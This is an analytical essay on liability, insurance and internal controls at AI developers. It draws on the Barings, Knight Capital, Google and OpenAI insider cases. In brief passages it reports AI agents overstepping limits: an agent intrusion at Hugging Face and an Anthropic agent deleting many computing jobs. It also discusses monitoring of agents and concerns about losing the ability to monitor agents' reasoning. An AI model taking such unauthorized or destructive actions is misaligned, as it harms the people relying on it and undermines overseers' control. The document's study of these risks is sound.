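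Regulators are already questioning AI developers. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic has disclosed an investigative demand from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency. The intrusion by AI agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, has also led to inquiries.

Internal findings can do a developer more damage than raw logs. A log shows what happened, but a memo warning that nobody reads the log shows that the company knew about the weakness. Plaintiffs' lawyers and anyone looking for under-investment will ask who knew beforehand. A company that expects this question has a reason to commission fewer audits and put less in writing, so having few written warnings on file is weak evidence of good controls.

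Records can help a company too. When one of Anthropic's agents deleted a large number of computing jobs, the company had no log to confirm that the agent had made an honest mistake. If the jobs had belonged to a customer, the customer might have struggled to prove what went wrong, but Anthropic would have struggled just as much to prove an innocent explanation. Whether missing records favor the company or the customer depends on what each side has to prove.

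The incentive to avoid keeping records is strongest when a company first decides what to log. Andersen was convicted of destroying documents that already existed, but a company that never creates a log usually commits no comparable offence unless a specific rule requires one. Some new AI laws may require logs and penalize companies that fail to keep them.

One proposed remedy is to keep the results of internal audits out of court. At least 18 US states protected environmental audits in this way by the end of 1996. Arlen and Kraakman object that this also protects guilty employees, because nobody can use the findings against them. A narrower rule would bar use of the findings against the firm but not against employees. Arlen and Kraakman doubt that any firm would then hand over evidence of its own wrongdoing and trust the authorities to ignore it.

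### When the wrongdoer is an AI agent

Arlen's argument assumes that monitoring deters wrongdoing, but a developer can't be sure that it will deter AI agents. Suppose monitoring agents raised detection from 20% to 50% and did nothing else. There would still be 10 wrongs, and the firm's bill at the $10 million fine would rise from $20 million to $51 million. Even with the reduced fine, the firm wouldn't choose to monitor, because it would pay $21 million instead of $20 million. It also shouldn't monitor in this case, because society would spend $1 million on detection and prevent no harm.

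In practice, a developer monitors agents to stop or correct them. One correction can reach every copy of a model, so finding a fault early may prevent most of its repetitions. If the developer notices and fixes the fault after two wrongs, the total falls from 10 to 2. Even with detection at 50% and the full fine, it then pays $11 million instead of $20 million, so it has reason to monitor under strict liability. The perverse effect is therefore likely to be weakest for repeated faults that the developer can correct quickly. It is strongest for rare, one-off harms that monitoring reveals only after the damage, especially if nobody outside the company would otherwise have discovered them.

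The credibility problem mostly disappears with agents, because their behavior need not depend on whether they believe anyone reads the logs. It still applies to the engineer who decides how much access to give an agent.

The law on when a developer is liable for an employee's wrongdoing is not fully settled. Vicarious liability requires a wrong by an employee, and for some crimes the employee must also have meant to benefit the firm. Courts apply that test loosely, but an engineer who secretly sells model weights to a competitor is hard to describe as acting for the employer. People harmed with the stolen model would probably have to show that the developer's own security was careless. Vicarious liability fits much better when an employee skews a safety test to get a model released on time.

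An AI agent is not legally an employee, and it is unclear what legal category a court would apply instead. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that Anthropic, in the prospectus for its planned share sale, says it doesn't know whether the law will treat an agent's actions as a product, a service or something else, and that the liability caps in its contracts may not hold. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has rejected the idea of agents that "break loose" on their own and suggested that the developers or users who instruct them would be liable, but he also asked whether an innocent user should be liable for a result that nobody foresaw. When a developer uses its own agents internally, it is also the user, so there is no separate user it could blame.

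If courts decide these cases by asking whether the developer took reasonable care, good monitoring becomes a defence. Arlen and Kraakman show that this removes the perverse effect, because a firm that monitors properly owes nothing for the wrongs it uncovers. They warn that firms may still spend too much or too little if they can't predict what a court will consider proper monitoring, even if courts are right on average. A developer would have trouble pleading ignorance of insider risk in such a case. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that Anthropic's prospectus warns of company insiders with access to its systems, including people who might get a job there under a false identity.

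### Losses larger than the firm

Liability can't make a firm pay more than it has, a limit the economist Steven Shavell analysed in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem. In the earlier example of a $500 million theft, a firm with only $100 million in assets would decline to buy the $2 million control, even if a court would hold it liable for the full loss. It would value the control at $600,000 a year, the same as when strangers bore the other $400 million.

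Insolvency also undermines the composite regime. If paying for the harm would bankrupt a firm, an additional fine for poor monitoring has no effect. Arlen and Kraakman suggest that the government could instead inspect such a firm's monitoring regularly and penalise shortcomings before any harm occurs.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds little sign that the largest AI developers are judgment-proof. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, tests each developer against a sudden liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. This would be very unlikely to bankrupt Alphabet, Amazon, Meta or Microsoft, which each have net assets in the hundreds of billions, but it could plausibly bankrupt many start-ups. Trout considers Anthropic a possible exception among the start-ups, because it might be able to raise more money,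 and finds OpenAI's position unclear.

Trout used valuations of $300 billion for OpenAI and about $60 billion for Anthropic. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) put OpenAI's latest valuation at $852 billion, and International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* cites media reports in October of a possible value for Anthropic of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. At these higher valuations, both companies look able to survive a $20 billion judgment.

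A high valuation is not the same as money for victims, however. It reflects the profits investors expect, and it would fall after a catastrophe, just when the company needed to raise cash. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, along with a commitment to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing from SpaceX into 2029. (The loss looks worse than it is, because it includes changes in the value of financial instruments, as IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* points out.)

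The $20 billion test is also based on what insurers could pay rather than how much damage a stolen or sabotaged model could do. Every developer is judgment-proof against a loss of several trillion dollars. Trout's finding is therefore reassuring about large accidents of a familiar size but is much less informative about the worst ones.

Trout thinks other pressures matter more, including the race for market share, overconfident founders, and the tendency to leave costly safety research to rivals. Trout guesses that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash against a major accident. If that is right, ensuring that developers can pay for the harm they cause won't by itself make them careful.

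### When insurers reduce moral hazard

Insurance can make a firm with few assets take account of losses it could never pay. If the firm with $100 million had to insure against the whole $500 million theft, and the insurer cut the premium by the $3 million of expected loss that the $2 million control prevents, the firm would install the control. A premium also turns the risk of a distant loss into a current expense, which matters because, as Trout notes, managers often hold their posts for only a few years and have little reason to worry about a very rare accident.

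But insurance can just as easily make a firm less careful. If the premium stays the same whatever the firm does, a fully insured firm gains nothing from the control. If the firm had to bear the first $100 million of any loss, it would gain only $600,000, still too little to justify the control. The danger grows as firms buy more cover and as insurers compete for customers by under-pricing risk.

Insurers counter this moral hazard by inspecting firms, basing premiums on risk, and refusing to insure firms that don't follow certain practices. They can also refuse to pay a claim if the firm broke the policy's terms. According to Trout, insurance reduces harm overall only when these efforts outweigh the carelessness it encourages. Trout expects it to reduce harm overall mostly for catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than the firm's customers, because ordinary market pressure does least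 to prevent those.

The controls that matter most inside an AI developer are hard to inspect. Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off on its contractors' platforms for about a year, and the company hadn't considered those platforms a source of risk. An insurer would probably have missed the gap with a questionnaire but could have found it by running a few test prompts on the platforms.

Insurers also aim to reduce claims, which is not quite the same as reducing harm. Trout cites critics who have found insurers encouraging clients to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability. If no outsider would otherwise trace a harm to the developer, its insurer has the same reason as the developer not to look for it.

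There is currently too little insurance for either effect to be large. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, 1.5% of the amount in Trout's test. Anthropic was paying part of a $1.5 billion settlement from its own resources. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes Anthropic's warning that covering a catastrophic AI incident might be beyond the capacity of any single insurer "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate".

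Insurers are also narrowing their ordinary policies. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Some new AI-specific policies cover only a named model used for a declared purpose. A developer trying out an unreleased model on its own research would struggle to meet that condition.

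OpenAI has discussed setting up a captive, an insurer it would own, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη πιέζει τους τεχνολογικούς κολοσσούς να «οχυρωθούν»*, a Greek account of a Financial Times report. A captive sets money aside for claims, but it adds little outside pressure to monitor because its owner pays for the losses and decides how closely to inspect itself.

Trout would require developers to insure against catastrophic risks and would not let them rely solely on a captive, an insurer owned by the company it covers. Trout prefers a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, that would cover a few large developers. Each member would share the cost of the others' accidents, and so would have a reason to insist on inspecting their controls. The mutual would have few past disasters to base its prices on, so it would depend heavily on records of near misses. Developers would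 be more willing to keep and share those records if doing so lowered their penalties.

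## Barings in 1995 and Knight Capital in 2012

Liability and insurance make a firm more careful only if it responds to the prospect of losing money. Two financial firms went without cheap controls and lost enormous sums, even though most of the money belonged to their owners. An employee caused the loss at Barings, a British merchant bank more than 230 years old, and an automated trading system caused the loss at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker.

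### One employee with two jobs

From 1992 Nick Leeson ran Barings Futures Singapore, a small subsidiary that traded futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. His job was to exploit small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges by buying on one and selling the same amount on the other. Done properly, this carries little risk, because a gain on one exchange offsets a loss on the other. Leeson instead bet on the direction of Japanese shares and bonds, and hid his losses in a secret account.

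He could do so because he also ran the back office, whose staff confirm trades, record them and make payments. *Not Just One Man*, a case study that draws on the official British inquiry, compares this to letting a cashier bank the day's takings without anyone checking the amount against the till. Barings had not taken the ordinary preventive measure of putting different people in charge of trading and the back office.

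Policing was weak too. The Chancellor of the Exchequer told Parliament, according to Hansard (1995), that London sent money to Singapore without independently checking the requests or matching them to known trades. Barings eventually sent £760 million, more than twice its capital, as The Independent reported. The inquiry's figures, reproduced in *Not Just One Man*, show how far Leeson's reports had departed from the truth:

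| Period | Profit Leeson reported | Actual loss | Total loss so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | £8.8 million | £21 million | £23 million |
| 1994 | £28.5 million | £185 million | £208 million |
| January and February 1995 | £18.6 million | £619 million | £827 million |

Closing Leeson's remaining positions brought the total loss to £927 million, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). The bank's recorded capital was about £350 million. The Reserve Bank thinks Barings might have survived if it had discovered the loss at the end of 1994. The Independent reported evidence that the bank was already technically bankrupt by then, but its loss at that point, £208 million, was well below its recorded capital.

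### An audit without consequences

In August 1994, Barings' internal auditors found that the individual controls were satisfactory but that there was "significant general risk" of the general manager, Nick Leeson, overriding them (Mahmood, 1995, *The Role of the Regulators in the Collapse of Barings*). They wanted Leeson to stop supervising the back office, signing cheques, and signing off the reconciliations with the Singapore exchange and with the bank's own bankers. They also wanted an experienced person to run the back office.

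Management replied that there wasn't enough work for a full-time treasury and risk manager. Simon Jones, a senior manager in Singapore, told the auditors that Leeson would give up the four duties "with immediate effect". Leeson kept all of them, and no senior manager in London checked.

Jones later gave a court his reasons, which The Independent reported in *I should have stopped Leeson, admits Barings director*. He said that Peter Norris, the chief executive of Barings' investment bank, had told him to put problems in the New York office first. The final report had also arrived on 1 November in a confidential envelope addressed to a manager who was away. The judge asked why Jones hadn't just sent Leeson the report and told him to get on with it. Jones had an obvious interest in spreading the blame, but even by his own account the problem was a lack of attention. An internal audit protects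 a bank or an AI developer only if someone is required to act on its findings.

It was also unclear who had to act. Leeson reported to managers in Singapore on administration and to others abroad on trading. According to *Not Just One Man*, the two Singapore managers said they didn't feel responsible for his operations. A manager in London and a colleague in Tokyo each thought the other supervised his daily trading.

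Several people had noticed something wrong. London treasury staff distrusted Leeson's requests for money because the amounts were usually split equally between the bank's own trades and its clients', which was hardly possible if the figures were real. In January 1995 the Singapore exchange wrote to ask about a shortfall in the secret account, and Jones let Leeson draft the reply. The same month, the outside auditors asked about a missing payment of about £50 million. After Leeson disappeared in February, managers found the account within hours, according to The Independent's *Cover-up sealed the fate of Barings*, so looking for it earlier would have taken very little effort.

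The Chancellor warned against judging in hindsight, saying of those who had lost their jobs that "it never crossed their minds" that they were part of something so large. Outside auditors had also called the Singapore controls satisfactory. This is a fair defence of managers for not foreseeing a loss of £827 million, but a much weaker one for leaving Leeson in both jobs, because the internal auditors had identified him, the risk and the remedy.

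### Bonuses and the missing questions

Barings paid half its profits as bonuses. For 1994 it reported a profit of £204.8 million before bonuses and tax, so the bonus pool was £102.4 million. Davis (1995), in *Barings brought down by old-style approach*, calculates that Leeson's losses would have cut the profit to £19.8 million and the pool to £9.9 million. Leeson was due a bonus of £450,000.

Under this system, staff received half of every extra pound of profit, but they could lose no more than the bonus pool. The eventual loss was nine times that year's pool. The Independent reported that even after the collapse, the bank's new owner planned to pay about £95 million in bonuses to keep staff, though the main-board directors waived theirs.

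Strong profits from a supposedly low-risk business that competitors could copy should have worried senior managers. Peter Baring, the chairman, found the profits "pleasantly surprising". Outside owners might have asked harder questions, but a charitable foundation held most of the shares, and Davis writes that Barings had no active shareholders except its own directors and employees.

Norris denied to a parliamentary committee that an expected £1 million bonus explained his failure to spot the trading, according to The Independent's *Norris*. That is plausible if it means he did not knowingly accept the risk. The new owner removed 21 senior executives, and Norris and James Bax, the regional manager, were later banned from being company directors for four years, as the Taipei Times (2005) recounts. Anyone who understood the danger therefore had selfish reasons to investigate. The bonuses more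 likely made managers slow to question good news.

Inspectors appointed by Singapore's finance ministry went further, accusing Norris and Bax of concealing the importance of the £50 million discrepancy and discouraging independent investigation. Both men denied it. If the inspectors were right, some managers were by then protecting themselves at the owners' expense, which is worse than inattention.

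The owners lost everything when the Dutch group ING bought the bank for £1 in March 1995. The loss exceeded the bank's recorded capital by nearly £600 million, but ING presumably thought the business was worth at least what it would cost to rescue. In that case, the old owners covered much of the excess by giving up the business. Bondholders also lost money, but taxpayers did not fund a rescue. Lawsuits recovered relatively little. One firm of auditors reportedly paid about £75 million to settle, and a claim of more than £1 billion against another, Deloitte & Touche, recovered just over £1.5 million, according to 7KBW's *Barings -v- Coopers & Lybrand* (2003), a case note from a barristers' chambers involved in the litigation. The judge held the bank largely to blame, according to Mesure's *Court rules Deloitte was negligent in Barings collapse* (2003).

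### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. In July 2012 it began installing new software on the eight servers that sent many of its orders to the exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes in detail what followed. Knight settled without admitting or denying the order's findings.

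A technician forgot to copy the new software to one of Knight's eight servers. That server still held old code, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the signal that switched the old code on. In 2005 Knight had moved the function that stopped the old code from trading once an order was filled, and had not retested the code. When customers' orders reached the server on the morning of 1 August, it kept buying and selling after it had filled them.

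Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. This unintentionally left it holding about $3.5 billion of some stocks and short about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

Knight did not require a second technician to check new software on these servers, although other groups at the company had written procedures for installing code. The SEC thinks "a simple double-check" could have prevented the disaster. Knight had another chance to catch the fault that morning, when an internal system sent staff 97 emails pointing to it between 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

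Once trading started, the most important control Knight lacked was an automatic limit. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped new orders when the account exceeded it. Knight's total positions grew to more than 3,000 times that amount. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but it didn't show the limits or give automatic warnings, and they couldn't quickly tell where the trades were coming from. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, and the old code started running there too.

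Nobody at Knight seems to have known about the eighth server beforehand. But the company had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate real prices. Knight fixed that problem but did not ask more broadly whether it could stop mistaken orders. Its compliance reviews mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, which could not reveal missing controls.

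### The market access rule

Knight was already legally required to have better controls. The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010, and most of it applied from July 2011. The rule requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders beyond preset financial limits. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

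In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate that said only that the company had "processes" to comply, wording the SEC attributes to an unintentional drafting error. The chief executive and the eight senior employees who had signed a supporting report all believed that the controls met the rule. The requirement made senior people sign off on the controls but did not make them find out what was missing.

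In October 2013, the SEC announced its first enforcement action under the rule, and Knight paid a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013). Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls and adopt the recommendations. The penalty was less than 3% of the $460 million Knight had already lost. If the prospect of that loss had not led the company to install an automatic limit, the prospect of losing another $12 million was unlikely to. The consultant's review probably did more to improve the controls, because it required specific changes.

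### Cost, loss and hindsight

The missing controls would have cost far less than the losses. If an experienced back-office manager in Singapore had cost Barings £200,000 a year, less than half of Leeson's proposed bonus, preventing one such collapse every 1,750 years would have covered the expense, even counting only the £350 million of recorded capital. If a second check at Knight had cost $2,000 and the company had installed new software 100 times a year, the checks would have cost $200,000 a year and paid for themselves by preventing one $460 million loss every 2,300 years.

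Those figures rely on hindsight because they include only the cost of the control that turned out to matter. A broker has many places where a second check might prevent a disaster. If Knight had 100 such places and each check cost $200,000 a year, the checks would cost $20 million a year in total and would need to prevent a loss of this size every 23 years to break even. They might still be worth the money, but that is no longer obvious.

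Whether the second check was worth its cost also depends on how many firms went without it and suffered no harm. If 1,000 brokers had skipped it for ten years and only Knight had a disaster, the average loss would be $46,000 per broker per year, and a check costing each broker $200,000 a year would be a waste of money. The true number of such brokers is unknown. Knight had the faulty old code on its servers for seven years before anything happened.

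Knight is therefore more clearly at fault for lacking the automatic limit than for lacking the second check. A limit on the whole firm's positions would have contained the damage from any runaway system, so Knight didn't need to guess which server would fail. Such limits were also well known. The law required one, and one of Knight's own trading groups already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies. The drawback is that a limit will sometimes stop legitimate trading at a bad moment. But Knight apparently didn't reject the limit for that reason, because its reviews never considered that this system might go wrong.

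Barings is good evidence of under-investment, however many firms with similar weaknesses avoided losses. Many small offices may have let one person trade and keep the books without any harm, but few can have had an internal audit that warned about it, along with implausibly high profits and unexplained demands for cash. Those facts made the risk in Singapore much higher than the average for small offices. Giving the cheques and reconciliations to someone else would also have cost almost nothing, even if Barings was right that there was too little work for a full-time risk manager.

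### Neglect of the firm's own losses

An externality cannot explain much of the weakness in Barings' and Knight's controls. Knight's trades moved the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10%, but the SEC found that some other traders got worse prices and others got better ones. Much of a trading loss is a gain for the other side of the trade. Barings and Knight therefore had, if anything, more reason to prevent these losses than society as a whole did. If firms neglected only other people's losses, we would expect both to have spent too much on control.

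Outsiders suffered some harm. Lord Eatwell, an opposition peer, claimed that the collapse of Barings sharply raised borrowing costs for all British merchant banks, but he was arguing for tighter regulation and gave no figures (Hansard, 1995). Knight's error nearly bankrupted the company, according to Finance Magnates' *A Costly Error* (2013), and could have done more damage if it had. Even so, the owners' losses alone were large enough to justify better controls.

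The explanation must partly lie inside the firms. Managers at Barings shared in reported profits but had no comparable reward for checking them, an acute case of the multitask problem. There is no similar evidence about pay at Knight, where inattention seems a sufficient explanation. The company had the relevant information in its emails and on its screens, but had not assigned anyone to act on it.

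These two cases weaken the argument that AI developers will guard their model weights well because theft would hurt them so badly. Increasing a developer's liability would not necessarily help, since Barings and Knight already stood to lose enough to destroy them. Barings could have addressed its problem more directly by giving someone outside the trading business the power to take away Leeson's second job. Knight needed a system that stopped trading automatically, because 45 minutes was too short for its staff to work out what was wrong.

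## Employee cases at Google and OpenAI

Google had most of the controls a security consultant would recommend, unlike Barings and Knight, which lacked basic ones. Even so, a Google engineer sent confidential files to a personal account for nearly a year without anyone noticing.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to work on software for the data centres where it trains AI models. His job gave him access to confidential designs for its chips and computing systems. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded such files to a personal cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. Prosecutors counted more than 1,000 files, up from 500 in the department's earlier *Indictment* (2024). The files described how to build and run an AI supercomputer, and the charges did not involve model weights.

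Soon after the first uploads, the head of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up, offered Ding a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. Ding spent almost five months in China from October 2022, partly to help Rongshu raise money, and by May 2023 he had founded his own start-up, Zhisuan. He did not tell Google about either company.

Google restricted access to its most sensitive files to staff whose work related to them, and limited network access for employees travelling to China. It also monitored certain transfers out of its network and logged uploads to outside storage services. Software and human analysts checked badge and login records for unusual activity.

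This description comes from prosecutors, who had a reason to make the controls sound good because US law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. At trial, Ding's lawyers argued that many of the documents were open to a wide range of Google employees and contractors, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). Both accounts could be true, since thousands of people at Google may work on something related to AI infrastructure. The jury evidently thought the measures were reasonable, but a firm can meet that legal standard and still spend too little on internal controls.

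### How Google found out

On 2 December 2023, while in China, Ding uploaded a later batch of files to a second personal account. These were the first of his uploads that Google detected, and it questioned him within six days. Ding told the investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work. He signed a statement that he had deleted all his copies, and he kept his network access.

Three weeks later, Google learned that Ding had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing as its chief executive. It then suspended his access, searched his past network activity and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. It also found that his badge records showed him at the office on three days when he was in China, because a colleague had helped him disguise his absence.

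The first upload had taken place 19 months earlier. By the time Google discovered it, Ding had resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January 2024. The FBI searched his home the day before the flight. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he downloaded the stolen material to his own computer less than two weeks before leaving Google, which would have been after he signed the statement.

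It is easier to fault Google for the last three weeks than for the 19 months. Ding uploaded an average of about 20 files a week, which might not stand out in a very large engineering workforce. If a company with 180,000 staff used a rule that flagged one employee in 1,000 each week for unusual transfers, its analysts would have 180 cases a week to investigate. At two hours per case, that would require nine analysts, or about $2.7 million a year at $300,000 each. Google could easily afford that, but the rule might still have missed Ding.

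By 8 December, however, Google knew that a particular employee had sent company files to a personal account while in China. Google took his word instead of searching his past uploads, although the logs already existed and the search would probably have taken about a day.

### Ding's conviction and sentence

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage after deliberating for three hours, Bloomberg reported in *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions. He found the evidence too weak to show that, at the time of the thefts, Ding "knew or intended" that they would benefit the Chinese government, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

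The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Prosecutors had asked for nearly six years, and Ding had asked for home confinement (Atkins, 2026, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*). Ding is appealing against his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

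Chhabria thought the recommended range of zero to six months was too lenient. Federal guidelines for theft recommend longer sentences for larger losses, so a range this low suggests that prosecutors had not established a large financial loss. Ding also had to pay more than $189,000 in restitution.

A sentence of this length is a fairly weak deterrent. An engineer who put the chance of getting caught at one in five would face an expected sentence of about ten weeks, although a conviction would probably also end a well-paid career. If courts treat such thefts this way, developers will have to rely more on their own controls.

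### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder behind the television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. OpenAI determined that someone had installed it around 28 September, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Meetings in the room often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments.

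Federal authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, on 9 October. Prosecutors allege that he planted the recorder, and he has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors say cameras showed him near the room, which he had no authority to use, about half a dozen times in September. They also say a camera that OpenAI later installed there filmed him checking behind the television.

In November prosecutors said they had also found dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings or conversations on his personal computer, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). They said the recordings were made "throughout September 2026" and that many might contain trade secrets. They also say he was in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government. His lawyers deny that he has covert ties to that government and portray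 him as an overly curious tinkerer with no worse intentions, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian account of Financial Times reporting.

The indictment charges him only with intercepting conversations, not with espionage or stealing trade secrets (Tom's Hardware, *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings*, 2026). Judge Alex Tse said "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now" when ordering his release on a $1 million bond on 24 November (Hindustan Times, *‘No spy story’*). Prosecutors have since asked for his return to custody (KQED, *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*, 2026).

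OpenAI says it used its own models to trace the recorder to an employee, whom it fired and referred to the FBI. In October it said it had no indications of this person "inappropriately accessing or exfiltrating model weights, source code, or customer data", according to Mint's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*. The prosecutors' later evidence concerns conversations and a photographed document, so it does not contradict OpenAI's statement.

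But OpenAI made that statement before prosecutors disclosed the recordings. The Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's investigation had recovered no files from the device's memory card. The company may therefore have known little about how much the recorder had captured. OpenAI also called the device "sophisticated", whereas the complaint describes a model that sells for $24 on Amazon.

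### What a two-day discovery proves

OpenAI's handling of a hidden recorder was good in some respects. The company found it after two days in a routine check, according to Antena 3, and identified a suspect in little more than a week.

However, finding one recorder quickly is weak evidence of how often OpenAI checks the room. If someone plants a recorder at a random time and leaves it there, a weekly check that always detects it has a 29% chance of finding it within two days, and an equally reliable monthly check has a 7% chance.

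Later evidence also suggests that the recording went on for much longer than two days. Prosecutors say Alfozan had more than 160 hours of recordings from the conference room and recorded dozens of meetings in three weeks. A recorder installed on 28 September and found on 30 September could have captured at most 72 hours. If the prosecutors are right, the two days cover only the last time the recorder was installed, and OpenAI missed the earlier recording for weeks.

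A company can't get back a stolen recording, just as it can't get back stolen weights. Prosecutors say that Alfozan appears to have uploaded at least some of the files to an online storage service. Even if the company discovers a theft very quickly, it may be too late, so it is more important to keep people out of the room. Only executives and their assistants could book the room, but someone else evidently got in.

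Adequate spending would at least have included a lock that opened only for authorised badges. OpenAI added a camera within days of finding the recorder, so cost can't have been much of an obstacle. A better argument against a camera is that it creates a new record of confidential meetings for an insider to steal, a drawback that a badge lock doesn't have.

OpenAI also seems to have had information that could have alerted it earlier. Prosecutors say that Alfozan repeatedly asked Codex, one of the company's AI tools, about OpenAI's meetings with a Saudi AI company and a Saudi ministry. Many employees probably ask such a tool about meetings for innocent reasons, so an automatic alert might have produced many false alarms. Still, both Google and OpenAI had records that were very useful once they suspected someone, but those records did little to make them suspicious.

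### Cost, loss and prior knowledge

The missing or weak controls, a search of past uploads at Google and a restricted door at OpenAI, would both have been cheap. A badge lock and a weekly check of a few dozen meeting rooms might cost $200,000 a year, which is very little for a company that investors value at hundreds of billions of dollars.

Google and OpenAI probably bore most of the loss themselves. Ding's lawyers argued there was no proof that anyone had commercialised Google's material, and his sentence suggests that any loss was hard to establish. The OpenAI case may also have harmed other organisations. Prosecutors found a photograph of a confidential term sheet for a partnership with another company, and Antena 3 reports that at least one recording captured a meeting with a foreign government. The US government evidently also sees a public interest in Ding's case, since the State Department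 has sanctioned his business network.

Google knew about this kind of theft long before Ding's first upload. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on its self-driving car project, had downloaded thousands of files from an internal server. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison for stealing a trade secret and called it the biggest trade secret crime he had ever seen, according to the US Department of Justice. Google's knowledge of the general danger is much less damning than the specific warning that Barings' auditors gave its managers. The colleague who helped Ding knew he was away but may not have known about the files.

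OpenAI also knew that insiders were a risk. By January 2024 it was advertising for an "insider risk investigator", according to Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information*. There is no public evidence that anyone had warned the company about the conference room.

Neither case is strong evidence that the company spent too little on internal controls overall. The clearest lapse is Google's failure to search Ding's history in early December, when it had a specific reason for suspicion and could have done so easily.

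### Thefts that nobody discovers

Employee theft reaches the courts fairly often. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had taken confidential files about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI. But court cases include only thefts a company has discovered, and usually only those it was willing to make public.

Ding might have avoided prosecution if he had stopped uploading files in May 2023. Google had logs of those uploads but apparently found nothing wrong for the next seven months, until he uploaded more files from China. An employee who copied the same material once and then left for an ordinary job would have given Google much less reason to investigate.

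Three known cases imply about six thefts in total if companies discover half of them, and about 60 if they discover one in twenty. Nobody knows which total is closer to the truth. A developer with no known cases may have better controls than Google or OpenAI, or it may be worse at finding thieves.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Stricter control of staff, the obvious response to such cases, has drawbacks beyond the money spent on security. In early October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. It cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but did not say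 publicly what the three had disclosed.

The researchers reject this account. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, the outside organisation OpenAI brought in to investigate its agents' intrusion at Hugging Face. In a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said OpenAI told him verbally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Korbak believes he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

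Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies having done. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the three said that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also worried that OpenAI's account of the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to disagree openly about safety.

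Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have evidence it can't publish without revealing the information it wants to protect, and a company can't let every employee decide which secrets to share. Google's experience with Ding shows the danger of accepting a plausible explanation too readily. According to Korbak, the dismissals happened around the time OpenAI found the recorder. Nothing public connects the two, but a company that has just discovered a hidden microphone is likely to be less forgiving about leaks.

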